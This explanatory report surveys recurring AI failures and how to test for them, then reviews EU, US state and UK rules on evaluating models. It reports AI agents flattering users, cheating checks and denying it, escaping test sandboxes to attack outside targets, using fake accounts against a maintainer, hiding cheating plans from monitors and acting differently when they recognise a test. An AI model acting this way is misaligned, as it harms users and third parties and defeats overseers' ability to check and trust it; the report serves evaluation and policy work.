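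Public complaints give a rough idea of what else goes wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports about agents, which an AI classifier sorted into overlapping categories. The classifier put 328 reports under flattery, 217 under cheating and 1,566 under "overeagerness", the largest category, which is probably too vague to test as it stands. Nobody has verified the reports, and they are a poor measure of how common flattery is because users who are flattered may not complain.

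### Flattery and false agreement

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by praising poor work or agreeing with a false or dangerous belief. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants from three developers, so the failure was known when OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025.

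The new version of GPT‑4o flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time (OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

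Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured it either, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The company released the update because of the user trial, and later called that the wrong decision.

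The trial was a particularly bad way to detect sycophancy, because people tend to like flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, and that participants in its experiments rated the flattering answers as better. A trial that counts approving clicks could therefore give a more sycophantic model a higher score.

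OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. It also planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. The announcement didn't set a pass mark.

Some forms of sycophancy are easy to test. Testers can ask a factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user insisting on a wrong answer, and count how often the model abandons the right one. They also need conversations in which the user is right, because otherwise a model that contradicted everyone would pass. Encouraging a delusion is harder to score, because graders have to agree on when a sympathetic reply endorses the delusion.

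Sycophancy has not gone away. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by an AI security company, lists a sycophancy rate of 17.0 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a Google model it added in November 2026. The rate depends on how hard the test's simulated situations push the model to agree, so it isn't the share of users' conversations that go wrong. OpenAI also found cases in which a model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, and a test that starts every conversation afresh would miss them.

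### Users at risk of self-harm

OpenAI was already testing its models' answers to questions about suicide before the GPT-4o update, so the difficulty with this failure has mainly been what the test covers.

Parents have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, after teenagers who had confided in the companies' chatbots died by suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility, and Character.AI agreed to settle several cases in January 2026. The lawsuits' claims are allegations, and they don't establish how often chatbots respond badly. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short conversations and could weaken in long ones.

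McBain and colleagues tested short exchanges in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025). Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions into five levels of risk, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three chatbots directly answered any question at the highest level, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish among the three middle levels, though the clinicians did.

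The result at the highest level is reassuring about single questions, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a user talks to a chatbot every night for months. Like the 25 mph braking tests, the study covers the right danger, but under easier conditions than those in which people have been harmed.

OpenAI reported a harder test in October 2025, with more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. An updated GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91 percent of them, compared with 77 percent for the previous version. Clinicians who graded responses on mental health agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time. The 14-point gap is probably real, but a gap of two or three points could come from the grading. OpenAI wrote and ran the test itself, and has since replaced the models it tested.

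OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The 9 percent failure rate doesn't apply to all of them, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test. Still, even a small failure rate would affect thousands of people.

A required test would also have to penalise overreaction. A chatbot could avoid every dangerous answer by ending the conversation and showing a helpline number, which may be a poor response to someone who has just started to talk. Clinicians can describe better responses, but their disagreements suggest that a chatbot should fail the test only for clear mistakes, not for finer points of tone.

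### Cheating by agents

Agents often work on tasks that a computer checks, and they sometimes satisfy the check without doing the work. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Gray Swan measures it in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. A model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, calculated for each scenario and then averaged. The table gives scores for nine of the 20 models.

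| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The failure recurs across developers. It also looks fixable, since Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

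Small differences in the ranking mean little. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, which adds less information than five new scenarios would. Different problems can also produce the same average. A model that always cheated in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, as would a model that cheated in one out of 25 runs of every scenario. The first model needs a specific repair, while users of the second have to watch it all the time.

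### How testers score cheating

Testers first have to define what counts as a failure. Gray Swan's definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one of its cases, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

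The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used a narrower definition when it tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. AISI counted an action as cheating if the action went outside the task's stated scope or the rules explicitly prohibited it. This definition is easier to apply consistently, but it depends on someone having written the right rules.

AISI then had an AI monitor read each full run, including the agent's written reasoning, and label any cheating. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated and most did not admit it when asked, so asking the agent evidently can't replace reading its record.

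Monitors make mistakes in both directions. If p is the true share of runs with cheating, s the share of those runs that the monitor catches and f the share of honest runs that it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a monitor catches 80 percent of cheating and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest runs (invented figures). If a model cheats in 10 percent of runs, the monitor flags 8.9 percent, slightly below the true rate. If the model cheats in 0.5 percent of runs, the monitor flags about 1.4 percent, and most of those runs are honest. With a pass mark around 1 percent, false alarms could therefore make a good model fail.

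People can remove the false alarms by checking the flagged runs. NIST, the US standards agency, did this for every case of successful cheating it reported from its review of agent tests, but warned that its tool could have missed others. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of scoring programming tasks: running extra tests the agent had not seen, detecting edits to the test files, and asking an AI judge. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests improved detection only slightly.

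Another approach is to plant loopholes that leave a detectable trace when an agent uses them, as *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does. A simple program can then count how often the agent cheats, without a human or AI judge. This suits a compulsory test, because the developer and the regulator would get the same score from the same run. But an agent may find a loophole that nobody planted, and someone still has to read the record of the run to notice that.

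### From passing a test to real use

How often an agent cheats depends heavily on the task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts at an early set of programming tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). A regulator who tested the same model on different tasks might have concluded that it rarely cheats.

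Whether an agent cheats also depends on whether it has seen a teammate cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Showing them that a reviewer had rejected the cheat did not reliably stop them from copying it. On a different problem, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

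In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. A regulator would therefore learn little about a product that runs agents in teams by testing them one at a time. A better test would put an agent in a team where one member has already cheated.

Faisal reports a similar case outside a laboratory study. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board, looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Agents in the test escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's newest models do best in Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, but a good score there is weak evidence of how a thousand agents would behave together on a much harder task.

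### Replaying the UK incident

AISI also had an incident that month and turned it into a test. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in its cybersecurity evaluations took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts, according to the technical report that Willison quotes. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an outside software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

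Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which other Claude models gained unauthorised access to a third party's system by mistake. An outside partner had told the models that they had no internet access but had connected them by accident, whereas AISI had switched the internet on deliberately. A test for this category should therefore vary what the model is told about its surroundings.

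Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases because it left out some runs that had internet access. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing 9.2 million of them, and found no others as severe. So the failure seems to be rare in Anthropic's records overall but common in the July evaluation, and targeted tests are most useful for failures with this pattern.

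In October, AISI published the results of replaying the incident in simulation, where an attack could not reach anyone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined what the model did in the replays and how it justified its actions, and asked it directly about the limits of the task. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

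*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) also reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not lower the attack rate. The replay let the researchers test, with little effort, a fix that a developer might have expected to work.

Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people involved were simulated. This happened to be true in the replays but had been false in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model concludes that the situation is simulated. That seems right, because a model that reaches this conclusion on poor grounds can also reach it about real people.

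Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but more often said they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

With enough replays, testers can put limits on how much of a drop in attacks is due to the model recognising the test. In an invented example, an old model attacks in 50 of 100 replays, while a new one attacks in 10 and mentions a test in 60. If the new model were as willing to attack as the old one and held back only when it mentioned a test, it would attack in half of the other 40 replays, or 20. It attacks in only 10, so its stated awareness cannot explain the whole drop. The calculation fails if the model also recognises tests without mentioning them.

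### Bloom and Petri

AISI built its test around one incident. Anthropic has released two free tools that automate much of this work. With Bloom, released in December 2025, a researcher describes one behaviour. AI models then invent situations likely to bring it out, simulate the user and any software tools, and score the tested model's responses.

Petri, released two months before Bloom, is closer to a general test than Bloom, which produces targeted ones. The researcher supplies short starting instructions for many kinds of situation, an AI "auditor" probes the model in conversation, and a judge scores each transcript for dozens of kinds of bad behaviour. The starting instructions still limit where Petri searches.

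Anthropic's first Petri study, which tested 14 models with 111 starting instructions, found a failure that few regulators would have thought to test for. Some models tried to report an employer's supposed wrongdoing even when the act was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets.

Bloom is better at measuring how often a known failure occurs. Its first published tests covered four behaviours, including encouraging delusions, in 16 models. Each test ran 100 situations three times. If results from the same situation have a correlation of 0.5, those 300 conversations give about as much information as 150 independent ones. If the model failed in none of them, a tester could be 95 percent confident that it fails in less than about 2 percent of situations of that kind.

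That figure depends on the AI judge being reliable. Anthropic compared possible judges with human scores on 40 transcripts, and the best, one of its own Claude models, had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. Anthropic also used system prompts to create ten versions of Claude models, each with a different quirk, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. These are good results for a research tool, but a regulator would want a judge that does not come from one of the companies under test.

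Generated situations may also resemble one another more than real ones do, because one AI model wrote them all. A regulator could reduce this problem by having several models write the situations and by adding conversations based on reported incidents. It could use a tool like Petri to look for new failures and one like Bloom to measure those that recur.

AISI has already adapted Petri for more realistic tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when acting as a coding agent in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage.

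### Training on the test

A developer that knows a test's questions can train a model to answer them well without fixing the failure, much as some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS crash-tested. Companies publish results on various tests of good behaviour, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether their training just taught the models to game those tests.

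Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which should prevent accidental memorisation. But when a model runs on its developer's servers, a tester has to send the items there, so a compulsory test would also need a rule against the developer keeping or using them.

Agents with internet access may be able to look up a test's answers instead of memorising them. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a task with information it was not meant to have. According to MIRI, Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which test it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. Blocking one route may not help for long. When the developers of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

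Training a model against the monitor that scores it can make a failure harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its written reasoning. With heavy training of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down its plans. A developer may therefore need to keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for measurement.

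Regulators can also withhold whole types of situation, which is more demanding than withholding particular questions. Efroni examines whether instructions against cheating also prevent exploits that they do not cover. A regulator could apply the same idea to training. If a model almost never uses the loopholes its developer trained it to avoid, but often uses others, the fix is probably narrow.

### Models that recognise a test

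Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model can pick up on clues that a situation is artificial, such as an improbably convenient file or a user who writes like a test script. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test example as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

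There is evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent, but the model also mentioned being evaluated more often in its reasoning. By altering that part of the reasoning, the researchers showed that the model took fewer covert actions because it was aware of being tested, and that it took more when it was unaware. Some of the measured improvement therefore probably occurs only in tests.

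A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than usual. It may behave better if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, but if it thinks the people around it are simulated, it may attack when it otherwise wouldn't. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by marking every result down by a fixed amount.

The most direct remedy is a more realistic test. Souly and colleagues made their imitation workplace realistic enough that the models they tested could not reliably distinguish its transcripts from those of real use. But realistic tests take work to build, and newer models may recognize a test from details that older ones missed, so a regulator would have to check for this each time it ran the test.

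Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can also try to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, by damping internal activity associated with tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. The method gives some idea of how much a score depends on recognition, but it may disturb other parts of the model, and outside testers can't use it without the developer's help.

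Records of real use provide another check. If a model cheats in 1 percent of test runs but 10 percent of comparable customer tasks, the test understates how often the model cheats in use. To make this comparison possible, the developer must share those records or let an evaluator inspect them, while protecting users' privacy.

### Old failures that return

Developers retrain their models frequently, and a change meant to improve one behaviour can undo an earlier repair. This seems to have happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, so only a test of the combined model could have revealed the problem.

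Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. It then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. According to Faisal, Anthropic reported a related finding in August 2026, that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A developer that changes how a model writes code therefore has some reason to repeat its tests of how the model talks to distressed users.

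The usual remedy is to rerun the old tests on every new version. For sycophancy, a few clean runs are not enough, because the rate is never zero and the tester has to detect a rise. Suppose the old version fails in 5 percent of test conversations and the tester wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a rise to 10 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of independent conversations needed with each version is about

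n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

An automated test can run that many conversations in hours, so frequent releases are not much of an obstacle to testing. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and testing each one this way would have cost little compared with training it.

However, the developer's tests may not cover every version that people use. Four of the models in Gray Swan's cheating table have downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can retrain such a model after its developer has tested it, and whoever retrains it would have to run the tests again.

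## What do AI laws and proposals require developers to test?

No law required OpenAI to test GPT-4o for sycophancy before it released the April 2025 update. Since then, the European Union's rules for general-purpose models have taken effect, and three US states have passed laws on frontier models. A developer could still comply with all three state laws without testing for sycophancy.

The state laws mostly require large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The EU requires evaluations, but developers design most of them and choose the pass mark. The table also includes a letter from US state attorneys general, a British law on child sexual abuse images and a US Senate bill, because each takes a different approach to testing.

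| Instrument | Failures it names | Is a test compulsory? | Who tests | New test after a reported incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Four broad risks | Yes, for companies that sign | Developer, usually with outside evaluators | Sometimes, as part of a new risk assessment |
| California SB 53 | Three catastrophic risks | Only tests in the developer's own plan | Developer | No |
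| New York RAISE Act | The same three | Only tests in the developer's own plan | Developer | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same three | Only tests in the developer's own plan | Developer; an auditor checks compliance | No |
| Attorneys general's letter | Sycophantic and delusional outputs | No, but the letter requests one | Developer and outsiders | No, but companies should publish changes to their evaluations |
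| UK Crime and Policing Act | Child sexual abuse images | No, the Act provides for permission | Organisations that a minister approves | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Several, including loss of control | Developers would have to take part in a testing programme | US Department of Energy | Not specified |

### Evaluations under the EU Code

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act gives little detail on what makes a good evaluation. The details are in a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but regulators presume that a company following it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta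 refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The Code names four risks that signatories must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each is far broader than a failure category such as driving into a vehicle stopped in the lane. Cyberattacks alone could cover dozens of situations and mechanisms, and the developer decides which to test.

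Some AI failures that are known to recur fit this list better than others. An agent that deceives its developer to cheat may fall under loss of control. Sycophancy fits badly because the Code describes manipulation as targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and a chatbot that feeds one user's delusion isn't targeting anyone. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, so a developer could add sycophancy or bad responses to suicidal users if it decided that the harm was large enough to count as systemic.

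The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) requires signatories to run evaluations for the risks on its list, and calls these evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle". They must be at least as good as the state of the art, and developers must try to prevent a model from hiding what it can do. Besides these tests for particular risks, signatories must do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour.

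Developers must complete a full assessment before releasing a model and send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the risks, the steps taken to reduce them and any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers also run lighter evaluations at trigger points during the model's life, according to the law firm Kennedys. A developer might run one each time training has used a certain amount of extra computing power.

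The developer also decides in advance how much risk it will accept, and may release the model only if the assessed risk is within that limit. A carmaker with the same freedom could have decided that a system for highway driving only needed to stop the car from 25 mph. But the developer has to explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable, much as it would in a safety case, and a regulator with capable staff can challenge a weak explanation.

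Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. A developer can skip this step if the model is similar to one whose safety it has already established, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable while few organisations can do this work, but it gives developers little reason to search hard.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office could use these powers to write one test for a recurring failure and run it on every large model sold in Europe, but the Act doesn't require it to.

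### California and the published framework

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

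The statute requires a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors and how it responds to incidents. When the developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The statute sets no tests or passing scores. It also leaves the developer to explain how it decides when a modified model is different enough to need a new report, so an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic might not need one.

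A published framework lets customers and regulators read and criticise a developer's testing plan, but it doesn't show that the developer's models are safe. SB 53 also requires developers to follow their frameworks, and they can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promises to run a certain evaluation before each release, it has to run it. But each specific promise is another way to break the law, which gives cautious developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

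California had considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because he thought that covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 grew out of their report. The new bill also applies only to the largest models, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as "a very light-touch approach that focuses on transparency".

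A legislature can require a test for a named failure and let an agency write and revise it, as Congress did with automatic emergency braking. There is good reason to keep the details out of the statute, because tests of AI models go out of date quickly. If legislators had written one into the statute in 2025, newer models might already recognise it or have trained on its questions.

### What New York removed

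New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act defines catastrophic risk and frontier models the same way California's law does. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, which may make vague frameworks slightly harder to defend.

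An earlier text of the bill from the New York State Senate put more weight on testing. A developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including through misuse or modification. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The version that legislators passed in 2025 also prohibited the release of a model that posed such a risk. The developer would have designed the test, but would have had to determine before release whether the model posed that risk.

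The final law has neither provision. It also leaves out third-party audits and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, those fines are 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue. They are trivial for the largest developers, and the risk of bad publicity may matter more.

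New York creates a new office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers pay for it. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) says this office may consider requiring more reporting or publication, including "post-critical safety incident information". The office could probably use this power to make a developer disclose which tests it ran after an incident. Ordering the developer to pass a particular test seems to go beyond that power, because the clause is about information.

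### What an Illinois auditor would check

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law goes further than the other two by making large developers hire an independent auditor. Starting on 1 January 2028, these developers must publish a framework and have it audited. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are now similar enough to act as a national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere.

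The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed version from before final passage, requires the auditor to report once a year on whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must also explain any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The auditor can see unredacted documents, can't have a financial interest in the developer and can't receive a fee that depends on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

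The Illinois audit would expose a developer that promised an evaluation and skipped it, but the auditor doesn't have to repeat the evaluation or judge whether it was sensible. When the FAA audited airlines in 2008, its inspectors compared the airlines' work with the agency's own directives. An Illinois auditor will compare a developer's work with the developer's own plan, so a company with an undemanding plan could get an excellent audit.

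Developers update their models often, so an annual audit might also discover a missed test long after users had moved on to another version. The risk of being caught may still be enough to make companies run the tests they have promised. Auditors would need agreed methods for judging AI evaluations, but the bill refers only to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which come mostly from other fields.

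### Incidents that the states might never hear about

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. All three states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. It covers four kinds: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury; harm from one of the catastrophic risks; loss of control that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrably increases catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out.

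If a teenager died by suicide after months of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged him, the developer would probably not have to report it. One death is far below the threshold of 50 people, and a chatbot that answers its user's messages hasn't obviously escaped anyone's control. A hundred similar deaths might not qualify either, because the threshold applies to a single incident.

Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code during the British tests in July 2026 doesn't clearly qualify either, because it did no known harm and the model was deceiving an outside maintainer, not Anthropic. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face come closer to qualifying, because they had also looked for ways to deceive a scorer. They were taking a test of cybersecurity skill, which isn't designed to bring out deception. Whether OpenAI had to report the episode would depend on whether it materially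 increased catastrophic risk, which lawyers could dispute.

The public can't easily find out what developers have reported, because all three states exempt the reports from their freedom of information laws. Each state will publish an anonymised annual summary, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The New York and Illinois summaries must also include any changes to the law that officials recommend, so officials could use them to recommend a test for a failure that keeps appearing. California's annual review of its statute is narrower, covering whether the definitions of a frontier model and its developers still include the right models and companies.

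These laws are therefore a poor fit for failures that have already recurred. They deal with disasters on a scale that no AI model is known to have caused. Preparing for such disasters before the first one happens is defensible, but a regulator who relied on these reports to choose targeted tests would learn very little about sycophancy, self-harm or ordinary cheating by agents.

### The attorneys general's letter

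Attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories (2025) addressed the known failures more directly in a letter to 13 AI companies on 9 December 2025 about sycophantic and delusional outputs. They cited several deaths, as well as cases of poisoning and psychosis, and warned that the companies might be breaking existing laws on defective products, deceptive practices and children's privacy.

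The letter contains 16 requests, including one for "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs before a model's release. The attorneys general also wanted companies to publish the results before release, submit to independent audits, and let academics and civil society groups evaluate models and publish their findings without needing permission. They wanted a company that couldn't stop dangerous outputs to recall the product, as OpenAI had in effect done with GPT-4o.

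A test would need a more precise definition of the failure than the letter provides. The attorneys general define a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", and they include outputs in which the chatbot presents itself as human. That definition would cover a wrong date for a battle. Their examples are much more specific, such as a chatbot assuring a delusional user that he is sane. An engineer could build a test from those examples, but two companies could run very different tests and both claim to have done what the attorneys general asked.

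The Pennsylvania Attorney General, one of the officials who led the effort, asked for meetings and for commitments by 16 January 2026, but the letter couldn't compel anyone to agree. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits on 14 October under their consumer protection laws. At least four of the eight had signed the letter. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

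A court order or settlement could require OpenAI to test for these failures, but like a recall, it would bind only one company. Levy cites Meta as a recent precedent. In August, Meta agreed to add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement, then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures because the settlement didn't bind them. OpenAI says it wants policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the position is reasonable, since researchers have found sycophancy in models from several developers.

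Legislators introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, of which 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). An earlier California law, SB 243 of 2025, covers a specific failure but doesn't require a test for it. Operators of companion chatbots must have and publish a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. A chatbot could make thousands of referrals and still miss the users in most danger, so the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many users needed one.

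### Child sexual abuse images in the UK

Creating a child sexual abuse image is a crime in the UK, even for a developer testing its model's safeguards, so such tests had to be made legal before regulators could require them. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let "authorised testers", including technology companies and child protection charities, check models during development, as CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems* (2025) explains.

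This failure recurs. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The failure is also unusually easy to identify. Graders will seldom disagree about whether a model has produced one of these images, whereas they may disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is too flattering.

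The UK's Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026. According to a government factsheet, the new "Technology Testing Defence" lets a minister permit relevant organisations to possess image generators for purposes such as testing. Organisations have no permission until the minister uses this power, and developers don't have to submit their models.

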